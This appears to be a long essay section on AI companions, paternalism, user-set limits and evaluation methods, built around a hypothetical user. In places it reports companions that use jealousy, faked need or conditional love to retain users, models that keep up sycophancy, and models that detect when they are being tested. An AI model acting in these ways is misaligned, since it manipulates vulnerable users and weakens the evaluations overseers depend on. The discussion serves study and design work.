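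A company's wish to avoid lawsuits doesn't make its rules bad. Liability law exists partly to make companies care about harms they would otherwise ignore, and AI companion companies have a financial motive to encourage attachment. A more useful test is whether a rule would make sense for users if nobody could sue. A ban on telling users that their friends don't care about them easily passes that test, but a script that gives the number of a crisis line and then closes the conversation does not.

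Users may also come up with their own explanations for a limit if the company gives none. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) felt their companions had less autonomy after ChatGPT moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, almost as if the company were silencing the companions. A user who sees it that way may feel she has to stand by her companion against the company. The company can avoid some of this by saying the rule is its own and giving the real reason, even if it is partly legal.

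### Users who cannot opt out

Consent normally answers a charge of paternalism. If Maya agrees to how her companion treats her, that treatment reflects her own judgement. But she can't waive OpenAI's root rules, however carefully she has thought about them.

It is reasonable to reply that the user can switch to another app if she is in her first week. After two years, switching would mean leaving her history behind, so staying hardly shows that she agrees with the rule. Accepting the terms of service shows even less because, as Manzini and colleagues point out, people who are just starting to use an assistant can hardly foresee everything they will use it for.

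A more promising approach is to ask which rules people would agree to in advance if they were well informed and thinking clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a contractualist justification. Hardly anyone setting up a companion would ask for one that faked distress to keep them online, so people would probably accept a rule against it, even one that users couldn't switch off. Far fewer adults would agree to a rule against romantic fiction. This suggests that only the rules against deception, manipulation and attempts to isolate the user should be mandatory, and that adults should decide the rest for themselves.

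People can also consent in advance to being overruled. Some psychiatric patients sign a Ulysses contract, agreeing while well to treatment that they may refuse when ill. Cholbi holds that even force isn't paternalistic under such an agreement. Maya could make a much milder arrangement by telling her companion one afternoon to say goodnight at eleven and not to give in if she pleads. The companion would then be carrying out her decision, although she would need a way to cancel the arrangement the next day.

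### Whether a default can be neutral

Some defenders of guidance reply to all these objections by saying that influence is unavoidable. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that people's preferences are often poorly formed, and that defaults, wording and starting points inevitably affect what they choose. They conclude that some paternalism is unavoidable, so institutions should steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

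The first part of this argument applies very well to AI companions. A model has to answer "You're the only one I want to talk to", and any answer will nudge Maya a little. She probably had no settled view on how affectionate a chatbot should be before she installed the app. A developer that ignores the question still chooses a level of warmth, most likely the one that raters happened to prefer.

Every reply has some influence on Maya, but that doesn't mean every reply overrides her judgement. An essay in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that writers who call paternalism inevitable are using a framing trick of their own, since readers tend to accept a question as it is first put to them. Dworkin also thinks that Sunstein and Thaler use "paternalism" so broadly that "benevolence" would do just as well.

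The argument also doesn't settle which default to choose. It shows that staying silent about cousins is a choice with effects, but not that a companion should mention them. And it applies only to defaults that people can easily change. Sunstein and Thaler's case for steering depends on people being free to choose otherwise, so it doesn't support a rule that users can't switch off. Sunstein doesn't think that nudges are always enough. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he accepts some requirements and prohibitions, including ones meant to save people from their own errors, but each of these needs its own argument.

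Critics of the new paternalism also fear that small steps lead to large ones. The essay in Cato Unbound gives the example of smoking, where banning it on aeroplanes once seemed a reasonable compromise and some cities later adopted full bans. Something similar happened much faster with AI companions in China, where the largest companies removed users' characters altogether under rules that required much less. A developer can guard against this by stating in advance what evidence would lead it to tighten or drop a limit.

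### Wishes that the product helped to create

The most distinctive reply to the claim that adults may choose for themselves is that the companion may have produced the choice. On this view, someone whom a product has trained to want something has a weaker claim to have that wish respected. The steering-vector trial, in which warmer models left people sadder when the conversations ended, shows that a product can shape what people want in this way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* quotes a user who complained to her AI companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you," though she may never have wanted poems from a chatbot before it began sending them.

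But an argument this general would discount far too much. Few people want to spend their lives with a particular person before they have met, and the wish grows partly because the other person tries to be charming. Parents shape what their children love, and a town shapes the people who grow up in it. As cindieknzz points out in defence of her companion's warmth, everyone's values come from some kind of training, and that doesn't make them false. She says that judging a thing by its origin, rather than by whether it holds up on reflection, is the genetic fallacy.

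So the argument needs limits, and one is how the user would react if she knew how her wish arose. Dworkin considers the idea that a hidden influence reduces someone's autonomy if, on learning of it, she would reject it and it would stop affecting her. Suppose Maya finds out that her companion says it misses her because that sentence kept test users online for longer. Her wish to hear the words had little authority if they no longer move her, and rather more if she still enjoys them. Most attachments between people survive this kind of discovery. For example, a husband who learns that his wife bought a new dress for their first date doesn't usually feel deceived.

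It also matters whether the influence served someone whose interests conflict with Maya's. A new friend who wants her to like him gains from it too, but he doesn't compare thousands of people's reactions to find the sentence that makes them stay. If an operator has done that and earns more from each extra hour, there is reason to be suspicious of her wish for an extra hour, but much less reason to be suspicious of fondness that grew because the companion helped her through a difficult month.

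A developer should discount only the wishes that its product created. Maya was already lonely when she arrived in the city, so the product did not create her need for company. If she had learned from the companion's jealous lines to mistake jealousy for love, the developer could reasonably give little weight to her wish for it to act jealous, but would still have to take her loneliness seriously.

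Even if Maya's wish has little authority, the developer doesn't get to decide for her, but it has reason to stop the influence, tell her about it and let some time pass. Manzini and colleagues mention what philosophers call ideal preferences, which are those a person would have if she were fully informed and had time to deliberate. Nobody can work these out from a chat log, so the practical substitute is to give Maya the information and ask her again some weeks later. Her considered opinion is better evidence than how much she misses the companion in the meantime, since people miss almost anything they have loved. If she still wants the evenings with her companion, the developer should accept that.

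The same test has to apply to wishes that the developer approves of. After six months with a companion that kept praising human contact, Maya might want to see more of her cousin, and that wish would be as much a product of design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that supportive relationships can strengthen people's autonomy by building their confidence, but that companions may also limit independent decisions by creating emotional dependence. An encouraging companion could do either. If Maya would be angry to learn why it kept bringing up her cousin, we should be as suspicious of her wish to see her cousin as we would be of a wish for jealous messages.

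A company is also in a weak position to dismiss a user's wish on the grounds that its own product created it. Suppose an operator trained its companions for two years to say "I need you", then dismissed users' protests about losing the line because the product had made them feel that way. Removing the line may still be right, but the operator caused the users' distress, so it owes them more notice and help.

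## Choosing a response for a particular user

Many of the arguments about paternalism depend on facts about the user that a companion doesn't have when it needs to reply. It can still take its decisions in a sensible order, starting with those where a mistake could do the most damage:

1. Check whether anyone is in immediate danger.
2. Establish whether the user is a minor.
3. Ask what the user wants from the relationship.
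4. Look for harm beyond heavy use.
5. Choose the least intrusive response that could help.
6. Say openly what the companion is doing.
7. Review the decision later.

Most nights the user won't notice any of this, because nothing she writes suggests danger and the companion already knows her age and wishes.

### Danger and age

The model should consider danger first because danger overrides what the user has asked for, including any limits she has set. People often only hint at it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of someone who has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply treats this as a possible risk of suicide. Maya's "You're the only one I want to talk to" contains no such hint, but "You're the only one I want to say goodbye to" would. When danger is imminent, the model should always advise getting help at once and never quit the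 conversation. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small separate model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with helplines. Defenders of all three stances could accept these measures.

Age comes next because it changes which kinds of closeness a companion may offer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 but doesn't verify it. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies its settings for teenagers and gives adults a way to prove their age. Estimating age from text alone will miss many teenagers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* used a language model to pick out Reddit posts by teenagers. In a test on 1,000 posts, teenagers had written 95% of the posts the model labelled as theirs, but the model missed 26% of the posts by teenagers. An operator may do better because it can also look at an account's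 history.

A defender of the serving stance might still object to OpenAI's default because an adult who wants a love story may have to prove her age to a company that already holds her most private conversations.

### Wishes, harm and the least intrusive response

A companion can ask in the first week, "What would you like these talks to be?" One person might want company on night shifts, and another might want to practise for dates. The companion can later compare how the talks have gone with what the user said they wanted.

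*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, may be better signs of dependence than session length. If so, a companion looking for harm should give more weight to Maya starting to open the app during meetings than to her talking for three hours one rainy Sunday. The study also found that existing measures of AI dependence matched poorly with how dependent participants said they were, so a questionnaire score can't replace asking her.

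De Freitas notes that the experiment comparing a companion with word games found the games more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later, so a daily habit alone proves little.

The companion then has several responses to choose from, which become more intrusive down the table:

| Response | Example for Maya | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | "What happened today?" | Always, and it is enough on most nights |
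| Ask | "Do you miss the dinners?" | Something she valued seems to have dropped away |
| Offer a setting | "Would you like me to say goodnight at eleven?" | She says she wants to change something |
| Decline one kind of reply | "I won't tell you that your friends don't care" | The reply would deceive her or help to isolate her |
| Interrupt the session | A pause that she can't skip | She asked for it in advance, or the harm is serious and milder responses have failed |

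The response also has to be capable of helping, which rules out reminding Maya that her companion is an AI.

Some evidence from smartphones suggests that a mild step can work as well as a drastic one. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment in which people gave up their phones for a week, used them for an hour less each day, or carried on as usual. Giving up and cutting down both raised life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable among people who had only cut down. The participants reported their own phone use, which people tend to do inaccurately, and a phone isn't a companion. Still, the result gives an operator little reason to assume that Maya would benefit more from quitting the companion than from spending less time with it each evening.

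Whatever the companion chooses, it should tell the user. OpenAI's Spec forbids a model to follow instructions silently when doing so would mislead the user. In its example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model says that it can't answer in miles, then gives the distance in kilometres. A companion that can't engage in romance could likewise say so rather than pretend to miss the user's hint. But the rule exempts instructions that the developer has marked as confidential, so a companion app could hide the things a user would most want to know.

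Finally, the companion should decide when to review its response and what would count as success. At each review, it should be able to loosen a limit as well as tighten it. Otherwise, a bad month could leave the user with restrictions for years.

Someone who favours the serving stance would have the companion listen to Maya and wait for her to ask for anything more. Someone who favours the limiting stance would have it decline romance with every user from the first day, before asking what they want, because changing its behaviour later hurts them more. The order of decisions fits the encouraging stance best, though it requires more patience than many encouraging replies show.

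### Tools that let users govern their own reliance

The least intrusive help is often a tool that the user controls, such as a limit she sets in advance. One user quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* turned a favourite character into an accountability partner that made it easier to step away, and added that "it only works because I set those limits myself".

The closest trial of this idea concerns social media. Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to carry on as usual or to use an app called Wellspent. Wellspent users chose which apps they found problematic, set their own time limits, and named something they would rather be doing. They could also mark risky times, such as just before bed. When they went over a limit, a full-screen reminder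 appeared, which they could dismiss to keep using the problematic app.

These reminders cut use of the most problematic app by about 29 minutes a day, but they did not significantly reduce problematic social media use, the trial's main measure, which covers things like damage to work or study. Participants also felt no more able to control their use. A similar tool might therefore reduce the time Maya spends with her companion in the evenings without getting her back to whatever that time had replaced. The trial lasted three weeks and recruited fewer people than planned, and one of its authors was a researcher at the company that makes the app.

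Other evidence on such tools is also short-term. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies, most of which lasted four weeks or less. Only 12 followed people up afterwards, and just one focused on adolescents. The review also notes that critics faulted early lockout tools for violating users' autonomy and for failing to change behaviour once the lock was gone. No trial seems to have tested user-set limits on a companion. Limits might work less well there because a reminder may interrupt the user just as she has started to explain why she is upset, whereas interrupting a video feed does her very little harm.

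A periodic check-in prompts users to consider what their time with a companion is for. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) proposes that companions occasionally ask users how the relationship fits into their wider social life and show them how their emotional reliance has changed over time. It also suggests software that detects escalating use and automatically adds more break prompts, which gives users much less say. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that many teenagers wanted healthier habits, and it recommends similar check-ins along with personal limits. Neither paper tested these design proposals.

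The timing of a check-in probably matters a great deal. A check-in on an agreed date, such as the first of the month, is less likely to feel like a reproach than one that comes right after the user says something affectionate. On the agreed date, the companion could say, "You asked me to check in today. Are these talks still what you want them to be?"

*Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes an unusually detailed way for users to control a companion's memory. The companion may recall only what the user has confirmed, in the user's own words. Each memory has an expiry date and a rule for whether and how often the companion may follow up on it. Maya could let her companion ask about the dinners once a month and have it forget Tuesday's angry remarks about her cousin after a week.

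In Verì's design, a separate system records worrying signs and can make the companion slow down or send fewer messages, but the companion never sees or mentions the reason. This protects users from amateur diagnoses, but it conflicts with telling them openly what is happening. Verì handles this by explaining the arrangement when people sign up and leaving it out of everyday conversation. Verì and one other person tried the companion for about a month, and Verì does not claim that it improved their health.

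Users should be able to decline most reminders too. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius says it would be a mistake to expect mandatory reminders to do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* found that people with cognitive impairments did not always welcome interruptions, especially when the AI was easier to reach than another person. But the people who turn reminders off may be those who need them most. An operator could keep reminders off for a few months, then ask once whether the user still wants them off.

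### Whether an earlier setting should bind the user

Suppose that on Sunday Maya asks her AI companion to say goodnight at eleven each night. At 11:20 on Thursday, she writes, "Forget the rule. I want to keep talking." The companion can't follow both requests.

She asked for the limit on Sunday with nights like Thursday in mind, and it is no use to her if the companion drops it as soon as she is tempted. But on Thursday she may know something she didn't know on Sunday. If her father has just gone into hospital, holding her to the rule would defeat her purpose in setting it. So the companion should ask once, "You wanted me to hold you to eleven. Has something happened, or is it just hard to stop?"

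If she finds it hard to stop, a short delay seems fair. A stricter limit could take effect at once and a looser one the next morning, as long as she accepted that delay when she set the limit. She would lose one evening's conversation. The limit should also expire, perhaps after a month, because she may no longer want it. The companion should give it much less weight if a partner or the operator pressed her into it, and none if she is in danger.

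Someone who defends the serving stance would lift the limit on Thursday without asking, because that is what Maya wants at that moment. Someone who defends the limiting stance might impose the overnight delay on everyone, making it the operator's rule instead of a tool users choose. The choice matters less in practice than in principle, because Maya can open another app at 11:21. Still, a limit can have some effect even when users are free to ignore it. Participants in the Wellspent trial could dismiss every reminder, yet they spent less time on the apps they had chosen.

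### Maya at one, three and six months

After a month, Maya talks to her companion for about 25 minutes a night and still has dinner with her cousin every Thursday. She writes, "This is the nicest part of my day." The companion can answer, "I'm glad. You've had a lot of new faces to deal with. How was Thursday?" Nothing here suggests harm, so the companion has no reason to hold back its warmth.

This is still a good time to talk about settings. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, views of a new chatbot shifted within weeks, so Maya's expectations may already be forming. The companion might say, "Some people like to decide early how they want to use this. Would you like a time limit or a monthly check-in, or shall we leave it?" Maya says to leave it, and the companion does. Under the serving stance, the companion would have waited for her to bring this up, while under the limiting stance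 it would also tell her now that it will never say it is in love with her.

By the third month, she talks for an hour a night and has started opening the app at lunch. She has skipped two dinners. "I couldn't face the small talk," she writes. "I'd rather be here." Her growing use of the companion is displacing something she valued, but anyone might miss two dinners in a busy month. The companion could reply, "Small talk is tiring after a week like yours. Was it a relief to skip it, or did you miss it a bit?" She says it was both. The companion asks whether it may raise the subject again in a couple of weeks, and she agrees, so it now has a date for the review. A defender of the serving stance would accept "I'd rather be here" as her answer and ask nothing further.

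After six months, the talks last two hours and the dinners have stopped. She writes, "You're the only one I want to talk to." The companion asks what happened, and she describes a meeting where nobody spoke to her. It listens for a while, then says, "You used to tell your cousin about days like this. Do you miss that?"

Maya objects. "Don't do that. Every time I say something nice, you try to get rid of me."

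A good answer would be: "I can see why it felt like that, coming right after what you said. I'm not trying to get rid of you. I asked because you once told me those dinners were the best part of your week. I won't bring her up again unless you do. What did your manager say at the end?" Here the companion accepts her complaint, gives the real reason for its question and goes back to what she wanted to talk about.

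The companion now has to keep its promise. It also should not treat her annoyance as a sign of dependence. If it takes agreeing to see her cousin as proof that she is fine, and refusing as proof that she is dependent, no reason she gives for refusing can count in her favour. She may be annoyed because the question was badly timed, or because the friendship ended painfully. New signs of harm, such as missed work or a remark that she wishes she could stop, would justify a new question about the companion itself, a subject she hasn't ruled out.

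If Maya then asks, "Am I the only one for you too?", the stances conflict directly. A defender of the serving stance might accept a yes if she is clearly playing. Under the limiting stance, the companion would kindly say no. If she means the question seriously, honesty requires a no, though the goal of supporting her other relationships doesn't by itself settle the answer. The companion could say, "No, I'm an AI and I talk with a lot of people. I do want to hear the rest of this."

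### Changing one fact about Maya

Now suppose Maya is 15 and sends the same message at six months. Under OpenAI's December 2025 principles for users aged 13 to 17, the model should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, avoid condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults, and set clear expectations. The model should also take extra care with subjects including romantic roleplay, self-harm and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour.

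Under these principles, the companion can encourage her to talk to other people without evidence of harm. It might say, "I'm glad you can tell me things. I'm an AI, though, and you deserve people who can be there in person. Who's easiest to talk to right now?" If she objects, it can apologise for the timing, but it shouldn't promise never to raise the subject again. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* partly explains this difference. Adolescents are still learning to handle disagreement and repair a friendship afterwards, and a companion that never argues gives them little practice.

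OpenAI tightened these rules in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the model is no longer allowed to use terms of endearment with teenagers and reminds them to take breaks more often. According to OpenAI, parents with linked accounts can set Quiet Hours and receive notifications in limited high-risk situations. Maya's message alone probably wouldn't trigger a notification. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, point out that teenagers can still turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, which may work against the rule on emotional dependence. They had not yet been able to test the new version.

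Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be adults and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A 15-year-old whose account was disabled would lose her companion and might look for another. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found that users banned from stricter platforms were turning to small, uncensored apps with weak age checks, whose developers could read their private chats. The concern about rejection behind the serving stance also applies to a friendless teenager. It is a reason to phrase the limit kindly, but it does not justify offering her a virtual boyfriend.

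If Maya is an adult but housebound, the dinners may have stopped because she can't get to them. In that case, her two hours a night with the companion replace much less human contact, and urging her to go out would be cruel. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) raises particular concern about people whose loneliness comes from disability, remoteness or irregular work, because a chatbot can't substitute for the human contact they lack. The concern is reasonable, but withholding the chatbot doesn't provide that contact either. The companion could say, "I'm here as long as you like tonight. Would you want your cousin to come to you one week, or call?"

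The case for the serving stance is strongest for this user. An encouraging companion would keep looking for people who can reach her, and would ask again if her health improved. A defender of the limiting stance would point out that she would lose more than most users if the company shut down, so the companion should still not promise that it will always be there.

If Maya's mother died three weeks ago, the same signs mean much less, because grieving people often sleep badly and avoid company. The companion should mostly listen and put off any judgement about reliance for some months. *Digital Companionship* describes a 41-year-old woman, isolated by her divorce, who valued the lasting warmth and comfort her chatbot gave her. About a third of the users in that study also reported negative effects, including shame about the relationship, so the companion shouldn't make Maya feel she has to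 explain herself.

Bereavement makes the check for danger more important. If Maya writes, "I just want to be with her," the companion should ask plainly whether she is thinking of ending her life. It can also mention her cousin earlier than usual, because her cousin knew her mother and can remember her too. If Maya asked the companion to speak as her mother, a defender of the serving stance might want it to agree, while a defender of the limiting stance would want it to refuse and perhaps offer to help her write down what she remembers.

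If Maya is leaving an abusive partner, the partner may have access to her phone. Before the companion says anything about support, it should ask whether it is safe to talk and whether anyone else can read the chats. It should help her hide notifications and delete what it has stored. It should not suggest getting back in touch with her cousin until it knows whether her cousin would tell the partner. A domestic violence service can help her plan how to leave, and the companion shouldn't try to manage that alone.

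The companion's behaviour also matters more in this case. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes companions that made their love conditional on how much the user put into the relationship and presented themselves as the only ones who understood. Someone leaving a controlling partner could find this familiar, and might even mistake it for devotion. Even a defender of the serving stance should want firm limits on jealousy and exclusivity here. The stances might still differ if she refuses to contact a service. A companion in the serving stance would drop the subject, while an encouraging one would ask whether she'd like to keep the number somewhere her partner won't find it.

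Finally, suppose that Maya still sees her cousin every Thursday, has friends at work, and spends two hours a night with her companion because she prefers it to television. After coming home from a loud party, she writes, "You're the only one I want to talk to." The right reply is something like, "High praise after four hours of karaoke. Who sang worst?" The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes emotional dependence in terms of craving, submission and self-deception, and Maya shows no sign of these. The serving and encouraging stances lead to the same reply. A defender of the limiting stance would still not let the companion say that it loves her, even though hearing it would probably not harm her.

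The companion has only Maya's word that her life is full. It should believe her, because checking up on her would be far more intrusive than any help it could give.

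## Testing whether a companion responds well

After deciding how Maya's companion should respond to her, a developer still has to test how the model actually responds. The easiest test is to send the model a single message and grade the reply. A developer can repeat this for every new version, but it only shows how the model responds at the start of a conversation, and Maya wrote "You're the only one I want to talk to" after six months of talking.

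For longer tests, a second model can play the user. The tester describes a person and a situation, the second model writes that person's messages, and another model grades the transcript. A developer can also take a real conversation that an older model had and have the new model write the next reply, or sample live traffic to estimate how often users get a bad answer. Live traffic is the most realistic test, but relevant conversations are rare, and a user has already received the bad answer by the time the developer finds it.

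Anthropic has tested the same models in several formats on conversations about suicide and self-harm. These aren't tests of reliance, but they show how much the format matters:

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer conversations | Continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% appropriate | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
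| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 did almost as well as its successors on single messages, but in longer conversations it responded appropriately only about half the time. Part of the drop may come from stricter grading, since the longer tests also checked whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. A developer that tested only single messages would still have found little to fix.

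Models may also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on coding work inside the company. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 8.83% of simulated runs, compared with 0.75% in the original work, which several models had done. Nobody seems to have published a similar figure for conversations about loneliness, but a simulated user who sounds too much like a case study could also alert a model to the test.

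### INTIMA

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, built a public test of companionship behaviour that uses single messages. They picked 53 detailed personal accounts from 698 posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum that contained the word "companion". They then listed things these users described, such as giving the AI a name, turning to it in grief or preferring it to people. Three openly available models each wrote four messages for every item on the list. The final test has 368 messages covering 31 items, and leaves out one poor batch of four. The test messages are therefore models' imitations of how attached users write, not the users' own words.

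Another model, Qwen-3, grades the replies under three labels. A reply is companionship-reinforcing if the AI flatters the user, claims human feelings, tries to keep the conversation going or presents itself as better than people. It is boundary-maintaining if the AI points the user to other people, admits that it can't replace a professional, mentions that it is a program or declines a human role. It is neutral if the AI does none of these. A reply can show traits of both the first two kinds, and Qwen-3 rates each trait low, medium or high.

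In one test message, very close to Maya's, the user tells the model that it is "the only one who truly understands me". Google's Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day". Microsoft's Phi-4 said it was glad the user felt supported and mentioned professional counsellors. Claude Sonnet 4 thanked the user and gently encouraged them to look after their human relationships too.

The first round of tests covered these three models and OpenAI's o3-mini, and all four reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026) replaced o3-mini with o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, in the version they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Gemma-3's replies flattered users and encouraged them to keep talking the most, and Phi-4's did so the least. GPT-5 mini kept firmer boundaries than o4-mini, but users have criticised it as colder.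 Few replies from any model presented the AI as better than people, the trait closest to what OpenAI's rule on real-world ties forbids.

The conference version's main finding is that models maintain boundaries less as users become more vulnerable. When users said the AI was growing or learning, every model in the first round explained its technical limits. But when a user preferred the company of AI to that of people, o3-mini mostly validated the feeling and mentioned other support only briefly.

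The models also differed a good deal in the first round. When users spoke of love or friendship, Claude was the most likely of the four to decline a human role and to point to other people. When users disclosed something like grief or loneliness, Claude was among the least likely to set boundaries, while o3-mini set more. "Vulnerability" describes the type of message, not the person, so Maya's message would probably count as one about intimacy, however fragile she was that night.

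It is also unclear how many of the responses that set no boundary should have set one. Someone who has just written about a death may need comfort first, and a reminder that they are talking to a program would not help. INTIMA also counts follow-up questions that prolong a conversation as a way of retaining users. "Do you miss the dinners?" could therefore count as reinforcing companionship, while a stock referral to a counsellor would count as maintaining a boundary. Kaffee and colleagues say that emotional support and boundaries both matter, so a developer that trained its model only to score higher on boundaries would be misusing the test.

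### OpenAI's scores for emotional reliance

OpenAI published three results on emotional reliance in October 2025, when it updated the default GPT-5 model in ChatGPT:

| Test | Compared with | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | A model | 97% of replies complied with OpenAI's policy, up from 50% |
| Difficult conversations (n=507) | GPT-4o | Clinicians | 42% fewer undesired answers |
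| Live traffic | GPT-5 from August 2025 | OpenAI's own estimate | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |

The first result is a pass rate and the other two are reductions in failures, so comparing them requires converting the first. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact pass rates as 0.507 and 0.976, which means failures fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a reduction of about 95%.

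That still leaves reductions of 95%, 42% and 80% for the same update. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their figure would differ from the others even if the grading had been the same. They also used their own judgement, and clinicians often disagree about what a good reply is. The automated grader applied OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI says it uses its detailed guides to good and bad replies both to teach its models and to track their performance, so a model should score well when graded by that policy.

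The choice of test cases probably also inflates the 95%. OpenAI built the test around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. If two equally good models each fail in one conversation out of ten, but in different ones, a test made up only of the first model's failures will make the second look far better. The new GPT-5 may have improved a great deal, but some of its lead over the August version would have appeared even without any improvement.

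The estimate from live traffic avoids this problem because it covers what users actually wrote, but OpenAI gives only the relative change. An 80% reduction could mean that bad replies fell from 10% to 2% of relevant conversations or from 1% to 0.2%, and that difference matters to users.

About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave different scores for the same two models, 0.688 for the August model and 0.986 for the October model. The August model's reported failure rate had dropped from 49% to 31%, presumably because OpenAI had changed the test or the grading. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, so it is only safe to compare scores from the same table.

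GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI calls more conversational than its earlier chat model, scored 0.945, a failure rate of 5.5% and about four times the October model's. It may also have done worse in early measurements of live traffic, but statistical confidence was low. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly below its predecessor on the difficult conversations (0.785 against 0.812) but did better in live traffic, with high confidence.

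Both results can be true. OpenAI says its difficult tests are close to a worst case, typically very long conversations in which an older model has already behaved badly. A new model could therefore respond better to most users and still do worse with someone whose long conversation went wrong weeks ago.

More recent results are less complete. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on emotional reliance. The main table of difficult prompts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does not include that category. The GPT-6 Astra card has a separate set of tests for users under 18. OpenAI reports that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including emotional reliance, though the largest gains were in other categories. A model can improve on these tests by refusing romantic roleplay with teenagers,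 so the result is weak evidence of how Astra would treat an adult like Maya, who is 34.

The GPT-5.6 card also describes a useful way to forecast problems before a release. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, replaces the last reply with one from the new model, and has a classifier label the result. Using this method, it predicted that unacceptable replies on mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. The method keeps the variety of real conversations, but because it changes only the last reply, it can't show how the user would have answered or what would have happened over the following month.

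### Whether a model can change course

Maya's companion may one day run on a new model that inherits months of affectionate replies from the old one. Anthropic tests a similar situation by having a newer model continue real conversations that users shared through the feedback button. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder for it to respond differently.

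When Anthropic used this method to test for sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users in testing, and had reduced this tendency in Opus.

These very poor scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting ones with bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. In a different test, where one model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the conversation, all three models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 seems good at avoiding flattery in its own conversations but poor at stopping it once an older model has started.

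A companion also needs to change course kindly. If Maya's new model told her that six months of affection had been a mistake, a test might count this as a successful correction even though it could leave her in the same state as Sofia, whose chatbot turned formal overnight. A better test would also grade whether the model acknowledged what had come before.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating, but no separate section on emotional reliance. It does report that in conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 was less likely than Opus 4.8 to tell users that it would always be available. Anthropic considers this an improvement because it is more honest and may nudge people to look for help elsewhere.

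The card also shows how much a model's behaviour depends on the instructions a product gives it. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 responded appropriately 69% of the time without a system prompt and 90% of the time with Anthropic's Claude.ai prompt. A company that builds a companion on Opus 5 writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume that its app will reach 90%.

### Screening every turn

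A developer can also run a test during the conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) proposes a second model that reads each new message along with everything before it and assesses whether the relationship has become parasocial, meaning a one-sided attachment to a character. The model repeats this assessment five times for every message. If enough of the results are positive, the system ends the conversation or rephrases the chatbot's reply.

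They tried this on 30 conversations of 20 messages each, all written by Claude. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten had a chatbot that was merely sycophantic, and ten had neither. The results depended on how many votes the system needed:

| Votes needed | Parasocial conversations caught | Sycophantic ones wrongly flagged | Ordinary ones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
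| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The strictest rule made no mistakes in 30 conversations, but that is too few to show that it would rarely make them. Even with no false alarms in 20 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). A Claude model also did the judging, so it may have recognised its own idea of a parasocial conversation, and conversations with real people are less clear-cut.

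Repeated checks also create more chances for error. At five votes per message, a 20-message conversation gets 100 votes. If each vote had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a system that acted on any single positive vote would wrongly flag 63% of harmless conversations of that length (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Maya and her companion exchange far more than 20 messages in a night. Requiring all five votes on a message to be positive reduces this problem, though the votes will tend to share the same mistakes.

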